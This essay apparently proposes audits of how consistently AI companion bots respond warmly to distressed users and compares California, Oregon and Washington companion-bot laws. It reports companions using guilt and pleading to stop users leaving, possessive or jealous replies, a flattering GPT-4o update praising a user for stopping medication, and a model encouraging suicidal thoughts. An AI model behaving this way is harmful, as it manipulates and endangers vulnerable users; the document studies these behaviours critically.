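A questionnaire can show that a user worries about a companion bot, but not whether the bot gave the user any reason to worry. Finding that out requires sending the bot the same kinds of messages many times and measuring how much the warmth of its replies varies. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, though researchers have developed most of what one would require.

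### Why similar messages get different replies

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same message can therefore get a different reply each time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a guessing game for teaching students about AI, shows Gemini 2.5 Flash reversing an answer when asked the same question again after an identical conversation.

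A setting called temperature controls how often a chatbot picks unlikely words, and setting it to zero should remove most of the randomness. In *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, one model still produced a different conversation on every run at temperature zero. The same user could get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next.

However, random sampling probably changes the wording much more than the warmth. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) had GPT-4o play a shopper and answer each of 109 questions ten times. The answers took the majority position 94.4% of the time, and most of the exceptions were trivial. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) ran AI supporters through the same five scenarios 20 times each and found their messages less varied than those of human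 supporters.

Long conversations are another source of change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other and found that they drifted significantly from those personas within eight rounds. One likely reason is that the persona instructions come at the start and lose influence as the conversation grows.

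The subject of the conversation matters too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open models that tracks how close each model is to its default character, a helpful assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, coding and writing kept the models near the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

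The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where a reply fell on this axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be a reaction to what the user has just written, though not necessarily a good one. The axis also doesn't measure warmth, since a model can leave its default character by becoming either more affectionate or more hostile.

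*ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding sessions, but some of those sessions ran to 1,500 steps. Among 23 models from ten organisations, some drifted almost immediately and one hardly drifted at all. Compressing the earlier conversation, as software does when a conversation gets too long, did not reliably reset the drift.

A companion's memory can fail even when its persona stays consistent. The model keeps nothing between messages, so the app has to store the history and send the relevant parts again each time. If the app leaves out Monday's conversation about the father in hospital, the model will answer on Tuesday as if it had never happened. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 2,008 synthetic companion conversations. The models answered 44.4% of questions about the shared history correctly, and on questions about the user's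 state they did barely better than guessing among four options. None of the memory settings consistently solved the problem.

Safety filters can interrupt a companion when users most want comfort. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, an older test of 30 suicide-related queries, ChatGPT showed a policy-violation notice with 17 of its replies, although 29 of the 30 replies contained supportive content. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* found that, for the riskiest prompts, 24.8% of replies through the programming interface that developers use answered the question directly, compared with 4.6% of replies in consumer apps. The apps' caution may well be right, but it means that an audit of the underlying model can't replace an audit of the app.

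Companies also switch models, as OpenAI did within conversations, and some apps make users earn affection. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the companions in xAI's Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. The relationship level rises as the user spends time talking to the companion and does things it "likes", and keeping up a streak unlocks clothing. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* lists an affection score from −10 to +15, with 1 to 3 points for sharing one's life or struggles and 5 to 10 for a mildly romantic compliment. CyberLink is a software vendor and does not say it has access to Grok's code, so those figures may be guesses.

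An affection score can be perfectly predictable once the user knows the rules, but it makes warmth depend on flattery and time spent instead of on what the user needs. If CyberLink's figures are right, the man with the sick father would get more warmth from Ani by complimenting it than by telling it about the hospital.

### What INTIMA and CoMPASS measure

Two existing tests come close to measuring how a companion treats an attached user. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) drew 31 user behaviours, such as naming the bot, expressing love or mentioning grief, from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI. It used three language models to write 368 prompts showing these behaviours, then sent each prompt once to each of four other models. An automated rater scored each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming feelings, and for traits that set boundaries, such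 as suggesting human support.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Claude-4-Sonnet often resisted romantic prompts but set few boundaries with vulnerable users, while o3-mini set more with those users. The models kept much the same supportive tone whether the user expressed casual friendship or intense attachment. This is weak evidence of low contingency, but the audit used only one reply per prompt, so we can't tell how much a second reply would have differed.

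*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a 22-year-old student and a widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some conversations the user increasingly treated the model as human, grew attached to it or came to depend on it. In others the user did all three, and in a control condition the user did none of them. Five runs of each combination of user, model and condition gave 800 conversations.

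Two automated judges scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as returning the user's affection or joining in repeated reassurance. According to the main judge, six of the eight models encouraged the user significantly more under the combined pressure than in the control condition, and the two exceptions were both Claude models. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok, and models from the same company tended to score alike. The replies of an app that switched between companies' models could therefore vary much more, at least on this measure, than those of an app that stayed with one company.

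Under combined pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting human qualities rose by about a third of a point per turn. If a companion grew more intimate like this over an evening and reset with each new chat, its user would find it cooler every morning. *CoMPASS* did not test that, but the inconsistency would be unpleasant because the drop in warmth would always follow the closest conversations.

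Neither *INTIMA* nor *CoMPASS* scores how much a model's replies vary when it gets the same disclosure repeatedly. *CoMPASS* has five runs per combination, and its statistical model attributes 17.9% of the random variation to differences between runs. But the simulated user also wrote different messages in each run, so that figure mixes the user's variation with that of the model being tested.

The *CoMPASS* transcripts could still provide a small test of steadiness. Each simulated user opens with the same words in every condition, so each model gives 25 replies to each of four openings. But the openings are everyday ones, such as a question about a computer science exam, and none is a plea for comfort.

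### Collecting the replies

An audit needs pairs of messages that are alike except for the user's distress. For example, "Dad's back in hospital and I can't sleep" could be paired with "Dad's hospital has changed its visiting hours, can you help me plan the week?" Using ten pairs, on topics such as illness, work and loneliness, would keep one odd phrase from skewing the result. A bot that remembers earlier messages might comment on the repetition, so exact repeats should come from separate accounts, and repeats within one account should be reworded.

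The auditor then changes one condition at a time.

| Where the auditor sends the same disclosure | Main source of any difference |
|---|---|
| Two identical new accounts, minutes apart | Random sampling |
| The start of a chat, and after 100 messages | Drift |
| Two new chats, one in an account that has already told the story | Memory |
| The app, and the programming interface | Filters and hidden instructions |
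| The same kind of account, before and after an update | The new version |
| Accounts with low and high affection scores | The affection score |

Random sampling affects every row, so a difference counts only if it is larger than the usual difference between identical new accounts.

Most of this audit has precedents. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the live Replika app by creating paid accounts for simulated users. *Beyond Simulations* asked each of four models the same 30 questions about suicide 100 times and compared how often each model answered directly. An audit of warmth would combine the realism of the Replika study with that much repetition.

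### Rating warmth and responsiveness

Raters should see the replies in shuffled order, without dates or version names. They should score warmth from the reply alone, then responsiveness with the user's message in view, because a bot can be consistently warm without being very responsive. In *MATE* (2025), participants noticed that GPT-4o gave the same validation whatever they had disclosed, and one complained of "generic, surface-level empathy statements".

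One check on responsiveness is to show a rater a reply alongside four disclosures and ask which disclosure prompted it. If the replies would suit any of the four equally well, raters will be right about 25% of the time.

The auditor also has to check that raters agree by more than luck. Suppose two raters each call 70% of replies warm. By chance alone they would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover. If they agree on 90% of replies,

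$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.76.$$

Warmth is harder to rate than plainer qualities such as directness. In the comparison of apps and programming interfaces, human raters agreed on whether a reply was direct with a kappa of 0.92, and an automated rater agreed with them at 0.89. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reported agreement of only 0.60 on emotional reactions, the category closest to warmth and the lowest of four aspects of empathy, though it used a different statistic, on which 1 also means perfect agreement.

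### Three bots that are warm 70% of the time

Suppose an auditor rates each reply from three hypothetical bots as either warm or cold, and 70% of each bot's replies are warm.

- **Bot A** is warm at random, with a 70% chance each time.
- **Bot B** has long spells. After a warm reply there is a 3% chance that the next is cold, and after a cold reply there is a 7% chance that the next is warm.
- **Bot C** is warm whenever the user is upset and cold otherwise. Its user happens to be upset in 70% of messages.

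They have the same average and the same total variance, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The entropy rate, which was used to measure how unpredictable mothers' signals were, distinguishes them if the auditor accounts for both the bot's last reply and the user's present state. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes measures of unpredictability for chatbots but tests them only on an artificial text generator.

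For Bot A, neither the last reply nor the user's state helps to predict the next reply, so the entropy rate is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 = 0.88 \text{ bits per reply}.$$

For Bot B, the uncertainty is 0.19 bits after a warm reply and 0.37 after a cold one. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives

$$0.7 \times 0.19 + 0.3 \times 0.37 = 0.25 \text{ bits}.$$

For Bot C it is zero, because anyone who knows the user's state knows what the reply will be.

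| Bot | Warm replies | Entropy rate | Average cold spell | Warm replies when upset | Warm replies when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.88 bits | 1.4 replies | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 0.25 bits | 14.3 replies | 70% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 0 bits | As long as the user stays calm | 100% | 0% |

The 70% average is especially misleading for Bot C, because it depends on the mix of messages the auditor sends. An auditor who sent equal numbers of upset and calm messages would find Bot C warm half the time, even though the bot hadn't changed.

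Bot B has low entropy because a cold reply is usually followed by more cold replies, which makes the next reply easy to predict but also produces long cold spells. If a user sends ten messages in an evening, the chance that all ten of Bot B's replies are cold is $0.3 \times 0.93^9$, or about 16%, so this would happen roughly one evening a week. With Bot A the chance is $0.3^{10}$, or about one in 170,000. An auditor should therefore report the length of cold spells alongside the entropy rate. The kind of trial described earlier could test whether users find Bot A's frequent small disappointments or Bot B's rare long ones more worrying.

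Bot B also shows why the audit has to run over many days. If an auditor sent it 20 messages in a row, the chance of getting 20 warm replies is 39% and the chance of 20 cold ones is 8%, so nearly half of such audits would make the bot look perfectly steady. Each reply so closely resembles the last that even 100 consecutive replies estimate Bot B's average only about as well as five independent ones. If the warm and cold spells follow the calendar instead of the message count, as they would if updates caused them, sending more messages on the same day hardly helps.

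### Why contingency needs its own score

An auditor who ignored the user's state would misjudge Bot C. If the user's moods changed at random, Bot C would score 0.88 bits, the same as Bot A. If the moods came in long spells, Bot C could be indistinguishable from Bot B.

Taking the user's state into account fixes that, but zero bits still isn't proof of a good bot. Imagine a Bot D that is warm only when the user is calm. It would also score zero, because it is as predictable as Bot C, but it would turn away everyone who came to it for comfort. A separate contingency score can tell the two apart:

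$$\text{contingency} = P(\text{warm} \mid \text{upset}) - P(\text{warm} \mid \text{calm}).$$

Bot C scores +1, Bot D scores −1, and Bots A and B score 0. A bot that is always warm also scores 0, so the auditor has to check the share of distressed messages that get warm replies as well. That share is 100% for the always-warm bot and 70% for A and B.

Real users seem to want both steadiness and adjustment. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) reports that many people who tried a companion called Auri cared about stable persona, stable tone and continuity of memory, and also described it as adapting to context. It recommends keeping the core personality stable and allowing flexibility around it. Bot C's adjustments are too extreme to fit that recommendation, since few people would enjoy a companion that went cold whenever they cheered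 up.

### When the rater is the unsteady one

Rating errors make a steady bot look erratic. If two raters who make random errors at the same rate agree on 90% of replies, each would be expected to get about 5% wrong.

| Bot | True entropy rate | Entropy rate from the faulty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 bits | 0.90 bits |
| B | 0.25 bits | 0.54 bits |
| C | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |

Bot C, which is perfectly predictable, now looks less steady than Bot B really is. Using the majority verdict of three raters would cut the error rate to 0.7% and Bot C's score to 0.06 bits, but only if the raters made their mistakes independently. If automated raters all scored exclamation marks as affection, for example, the majority verdict would not correct the error.

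Automated raters can score the same replies very differently, as the two judges in *CoMPASS* did. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9%. They ranked the eight models in nearly the same order but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Across all replies, Claude's average score was 0.60 and GPT-5.2's was 1.26. An auditor who used Claude in March and GPT-5.2 in April would conclude that the bots had become twice as encouraging, even if every reply was the same.

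Companies update and retire the models used as raters, just as they do companions. The auditor should therefore save all the replies and have one fixed version of the rater score them together at the end. If the audit has to continue for years, each new batch should include some old replies, because any change in their scores must come from the rater.

### When users see a change that isn't there

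Users are unreliable judges of warmth too. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic version as expressing the most empathy, although an automated rater scored it significantly lower and the researchers thought the difference was obvious. People who misjudge a bot's warmth that badly could easily misjudge whether its warmth has changed.

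A chance run of cold replies can also look like a change in the bot. Someone who sends Bot A ten messages a day would get three cold replies in a row roughly every five days, and might blame an update each time.

False reports of a change can outnumber correct ones even when users are fairly perceptive. Suppose a bot changes in 10 weeks out of 100, and a user notices 8 of those changes but also reports a change in 18 of the other 90 weeks. Only 8 of the 26 reports, or 31%, are correct, so complaints on a forum would be a poor record of when that bot changed.

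Researchers can check users' impressions against scored transcripts, as suggested earlier for anxious users, only if they can match each user's impressions to that user's transcripts. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of a Japanese-language companion, could not do this because its consent procedure collected no participant identifiers. It therefore could not show whether the people the system served worst also reported the worst experience.

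With users' consent, researchers could show them pairs of undated replies from their bot, one from before the supposed change and one from after, and ask which is newer. Users who do no better than chance may have imagined the change, or they may have noticed something that single replies don't show, such as a lost memory. Their worry would be real either way, but making the bot steadier would help only if it had changed.

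## Oregon's ban on variable rewards, and what a consistency rule should require

A company whose companion bot failed an audit for consistency would probably not be breaking the companion-bot laws of California, Oregon or Washington. Legislators in all three states were worried about addiction, dependence and suicide, not anxious attachment. Oregon's ban on variable rewards is the closest to a rule against inconsistent warmth, but it covers only what companies do to minors on purpose. Several rules that would make companion bots more consistent are worth adopting now, because the reasons for them don't depend on attachment theory.

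### From California's draft to Oregon's law

The first version of this idea, in a March 2025 draft of California's SB 243, was broader than Oregon's. It would have required operators, the companies that make companion bots available, to take reasonable steps to stop the bots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These are the two classic forms of intermittent reinforcement, which vary either the wait for a reward or, as slot machines do, the number of attempts it takes. The draft covered users of every age.

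The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), describes the clause as a response to the addictive nature of conversations with companion bots. California's pediatricians supported it because they thought variable rewards could lead to compulsive use. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the bill, and the committee's staff noted that restricting what chatbots may encourage raises free speech issues.

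The clause was still in the bill in July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). It does not appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October. Legislators also dropped a requirement for regular independent audits, which could have included a test of how consistently bots respond. The enacted law requires notices that the bot isn't human, a protocol for suicidal messages, and reminders for minors to take a break every three hours.

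The dropped clause would have been hard to apply to warmth, because the draft's summary of duties didn't define "rewards". If a tender reply counts as a reward, every language model gives rewards unpredictably, because it picks its words partly at random. If only points and gifts count, the clause would not have covered warmth.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) solves part of this problem by making the ban depend on the operator's purpose. From 1 January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from delivering to minors, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise, a system of rewards or affirmations", if the purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend with it. The word "affirmations" extends the ban to kind replies. The words "or otherwise" mean that the schedule makes no legal difference, so a compliment after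 every tenth message is as illegal as one given at random if the company meant it to keep a teenager talking.

Oregon's law counts a system as a companion only if it is designed to remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A bot that kept no memory of earlier sessions could therefore fall outside the law, even though lost memory is one of the suspected causes of inconsistent warmth.

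Washington took a different approach. Its HB 2225 bans "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors and lists eight of them, including romantic bonding, discouraging breaks and excessive praise designed to foster attachment (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Variable rewards are not on the list, but the list follows the word "including", so a court could treat a scheme of unpredictable affection as a ninth technique. The stated concerns again included emotional dependency, along with sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, according to the findings of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of the law.

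*The Rest of the West* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the US in 2026. Idaho enacted one early in the year, and a Georgia bill that had reached the governor would require parental controls and, for some chatbots, age checks. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike AI that would make companies remind users to pause after two hours and intervene when users show signs of dependence.

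### What a purpose test misses

The man with the sick father got a cold reply on Tuesday because of an update, a safety filter or a lost memory. None of these was meant to keep him in the app, so Oregon's reward clause would not apply even if he were 15. The table applies the reward clauses and Washington's ban to several causes of uneven warmth. No court has interpreted these provisions, so the entries are only plausible readings.

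| Cause of uneven warmth | California's dropped clause | Oregon, for minors | Washington, for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra affection, meant to keep users chatting | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Affection that rises with daily use, by a fixed rule | Perhaps, as encouraging more use | Covered if meant to prolong use | Perhaps covered |
| A safety filter that catches some distressed messages | Only if a kind reply is a "reward" | Not covered | Not covered |
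| An update that makes the companion colder | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A companion that forgets what the user told it | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A purpose test is reasonable for a law against manipulation because it separates deliberate manipulation from software faults, but it fits the companion-bot hypothesis poorly. If unpredictable warmth makes people anxious, it should do so whether or not anyone intended it, because users can't see the intention. However, a company can switch off a deliberate scheme, whereas removing accidental variation takes continual testing. Legislators should want stronger evidence before they require that testing.

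Training could lead a companion bot to ration affection without anyone at the company deciding that it should. For example, a model trained to lengthen conversations might learn that holding back affection makes users write more. The training would still have had the purpose of maximising the time users spend. Oregon's clause might cover this, but a family bringing a lawsuit would need access to the training records to prove it.

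### Clinging at the goodbye

Oregon's law also requires operators to prevent a companion bot from answering a minor's goodbye with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or from otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. The evidence for this clause is much stronger than the evidence about inconsistent warmth.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations in two datasets and 23% in a third, and did so more often after long conversations.

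The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye (37%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. None of the 200 replies was manipulative on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

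The users were simulated and had talked to the companion for only a few minutes, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit doesn't show how often a companion tries to keep someone from leaving after a year of conversations.

To test whether clinging keeps users chatting, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies at random, and they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table below is again only a plausible reading of the law.

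| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) | Does Oregon's parting clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | No |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | Probably not |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | Unclear |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | Perhaps, as guilt |
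| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | Perhaps, as guilt |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | Yes |

Of the five tactics, hinting at something left to say kept people longest, and it didn't make them want to quit any more than a neutral goodbye did. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. But a bot using this tactic expresses no distress and doesn't ask for sympathy, so Oregon's parting clause probably doesn't apply. Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks seems more likely to cover it.

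People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The researchers found that curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect, and anger for some of the extra messages after all five tactics. They also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the pleading bot, "You have been more than enough."

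These results support a ban on manipulative goodbyes for adults as well as minors. They aren't evidence about anxious attachment, because each participant chatted with Jessie only once and the questionnaires covered curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, but not worry about the bot.

How much Oregon's clause deters companies will depend on how courts count violations. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual damages if those are greater. If a teenager said goodbye every day for a month to a companion that gave clinging replies as often as Replika did in the audit, the teenager would receive about nine of them. A court could treat these as nine violations, worth $9,000, or as a single failure to take reasonable measures, worth $1,000.

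### Companions that act anxiously attached

Pleading when the user says goodbye is one example of what *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls high attachment anxiety in the companion. The term covers output that resembles an anxious partner's neediness, jealousy and reproaches when the user has been away. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he wasn't happily married and was in love with the chatbot. A Replika user said their companion had told them several times that it would prefer them to date nobody else. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend".

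Knox and colleagues suggest several reasons companion bots give jealous replies. Companies may train models to increase engagement, the training text contains many portrayals of jealous lovers, and some users choose possessive characters. The researchers expect users of such bots to give up social activities to avoid these replies. They did not test any of these hypotheses.

A bot that seems anxious could easily make its user less anxious. Someone whose companion says daily that it can't bear to be apart has little reason to doubt its affection, though they may well feel guilty or trapped. If the companion acts loving when the user stays in and acts hurt when the user goes out, its warmth is conditional but quite predictable. The user would learn to stay in, which is harmful, but in a different way from the uncertainty that attachment researchers associate with anxiety.

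As an alternative, Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could say, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." The first sentence is what a secure partner would say. The second might violate Washington's ban on prompting minors to return for companionship, if a court read the ban strictly. It also makes a promise only the company can keep, as GPT-4o's users found out.

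### Rules worth having even if the hypothesis is wrong

A company should not ration a companion's affection to increase use, whatever the user's age. Unpredictable rewards can keep people trying long after the rewards have stopped, and the goodbye experiments show that people can stay in a conversation they want to leave. Both are reasons for a ban even if nobody becomes anxious. A rule could forbid companies to use time spent or messages sent as a target when they train or adjust a companion's warmth, because an inspector can check a training target more easily than a motive.

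Some adults may like a character who plays hard to get. A user who asks for an aloof companion should be able to have one, so the rule should apply only to rationing that the user didn't choose. It must also allow companions to set limits on abuse. Knox and colleagues propose timeouts after hostile messages, which seem fine if the companion explains why and says when it will be back. They also propose making the companion noticeably less engaged until the user makes amends, but to a user who doesn't know why it has withdrawn, that would look just like an update that made it colder.

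Replies in a crisis should stay kind. All three states' laws require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none covers the tone of the referral. Oregon's law does require clinical best practices for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a first referral, and clinicians could write guidance on tone as part of those practices.

Tone matters partly because safety filters make mistakes. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is suicidal, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 95 that were suicidal and 999 that were not, so about ten in every eleven crisis replies would go to someone who was not suicidal. If the reply is a stock paragraph in a cold voice, most people who get it will see the bot suddenly turn cold for no apparent reason, perhaps after they wrote about a father in hospital.

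A warm crisis reply might keep someone talking to the bot when they should be talking to a person, so the reply should first give the phone number and urge them to call. Companies could also test whether warmth makes people more or less likely to call. Another risk is that a companion that responds coolly to ordinary sadness but tenderly to talk of suicide could teach people to describe their feelings in more desperate terms. The crisis reply should therefore be about as kind as the companion's usual reply to a bad day.

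Users also deserve notice before an update changes a companion's character, and a period in which both versions are available. The grief that followed the changes to Replika and ChatGPT justifies this, as does fairness to people who have paid. During the overlap, users could move their shared history to the new version and get used to it. With notice, they would also know why the companion seems different, and may be less likely to feel rejected by a cool reply.

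A notice rule needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a user who told the chatbot they had stopped taking medication, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after four days. A strict 30-day notice rule would have kept that version running for almost four more weeks. A workable rule would let a company make an urgent fix immediately, as long as it told users the same day what had changed, why, and whether the change was permanent. To stop companies from calling every update a safety fix, the exception should cover only changes to the behaviour that caused the danger.

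How users respond to a change may depend heavily on whether they think it is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* analyzed about 800 Reddit posts from people whose companion had changed or disappeared. Those who thought the change could be undone tended to keep trying to undo it, by feeding old conversations into new models or looking for ways around the restrictions. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Part of this contrast comes from the forum, since someone who has accepted a loss has no reason to ask for help there. Still, the contrast is a good reason to give an overlap a fixed end date that the company doesn't keep extending.

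A month's notice that a companion will change also gives the user a month to dread it. No study shows how long the notice period should be, so a law should set a minimum and let users switch early.

Companies should disclose what a companion can't remember, because users should know what they are getting. A general warning at sign-up would do little for someone who is upset at midnight months later, so the companion should admit the gap when it matters. It could tell the man that it no longer has Monday's conversation and ask him to tell it again about his father. He may still be hurt, but he has less reason to think it stopped caring. Oregon already bars companions from materially misrepresenting their capabilities to minors, which might cover a bot that promises a teenager it will never forget. The British trials found that memory made little difference to most outcomes, so the case for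 this rule is more about honesty than any proven benefit to attachment.

### Who should end the relationship

Some researchers want companions that are designed to end. *"Death" of a Chatbot* includes prototypes of a companion drawn as a cloud, which people know won't last. When the user does something brave, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the cloud suggests that it may be time to finish. The user then goes through a closing ritual and a review of what they have learned. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Children were distressed when neglected ones died, but some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, which seems a gentler way to lose one.

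Nobody has tested the cloud on users, and it has a serious flaw. If a companion leaves when its user makes friends, the user learns that making friends means losing the companion, which is a strong incentive to stay lonely, especially for someone who already fears abandonment. A companion that decides by itself when to leave is also less dependable than one that stays, even if it leaves gracefully.

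On Reddit, people who had ended the relationship themselves wrote with more sense of closure than people did after a company changed their companion. One user who ended it had come out as transgender with the companion's encouragement, then left because they wanted to live offline. The choice may not have produced the closure, because people who choose to leave may already have been readier to go. But a law can protect that choice without much burden by requiring companies to let users leave without the bot pleading with them to stay, give a copy of the conversations to anyone who wants one, and publish a shutdown plan at launch, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

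### The steadiness rule has to wait for evidence

A direct consistency rule might require companion bots to give similarly caring replies when users express similar distress in similar circumstances, unless users can see the reason for the difference. Unlike Oregon's law, it would cover accidental inconsistency. It would also be the only rule here that depends mainly on the hypothesis that inconsistent companion bots foster anxious attachment, which no trial has yet tested by varying consistency and measuring anxiety.

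Enforcing such a rule too early could make companions worse. In the first section's example, the erratic bot scored 9 for warmth on some replies to sad messages and 4 on others. Its maker could pass a consistency test by raising all these replies to 9, but it could also pass by lowering them all to 4, which would probably be easier to defend in court. The rule would therefore need a minimum standard of care for replies to distressed messages, and regulators would have to decide how kind those replies must be.

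Setting a very high minimum for warmth is also risky. In the British trials, chatbots that were warm all the time left people sadder when the conversations ended, with no measurable gain in mental health. A consistency rule doesn't have to require great warmth, because a moderately friendly companion can be as predictable as an adoring one. Knox and colleagues worry that companions that are always warm and never critical will leave users less able to tolerate friction with people, but they also point out that a companion can stay warm while it corrects a mistake or refuses a harmful request.

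A bot could easily cheat on a consistency test by answering every sad message with the same tender paragraph. Any test would therefore need to score responsiveness and contingency separately, as in the audit described earlier, which is a lot to ask of a small company when the theory behind it is untested. A law on tone would also regulate expression more directly than a law on notices, so it would probably face stronger free speech objections than California's bill did.

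For now, legislators could require large companion companies to measure their bots' steadiness and publish the results, without setting a limit. The independent audits that California's legislators dropped would have suited this purpose. The published figures would show which companions are erratic enough for the trial suggested earlier, in which a company makes its bot steadier for some users. If those users became less anxious about the bot, a limit would be justified, and the trial would indicate roughly where to set it. If they didn't, legislators could leave tone to the companies and enforce the rules on manipulation, crises, updates, memory and endings.
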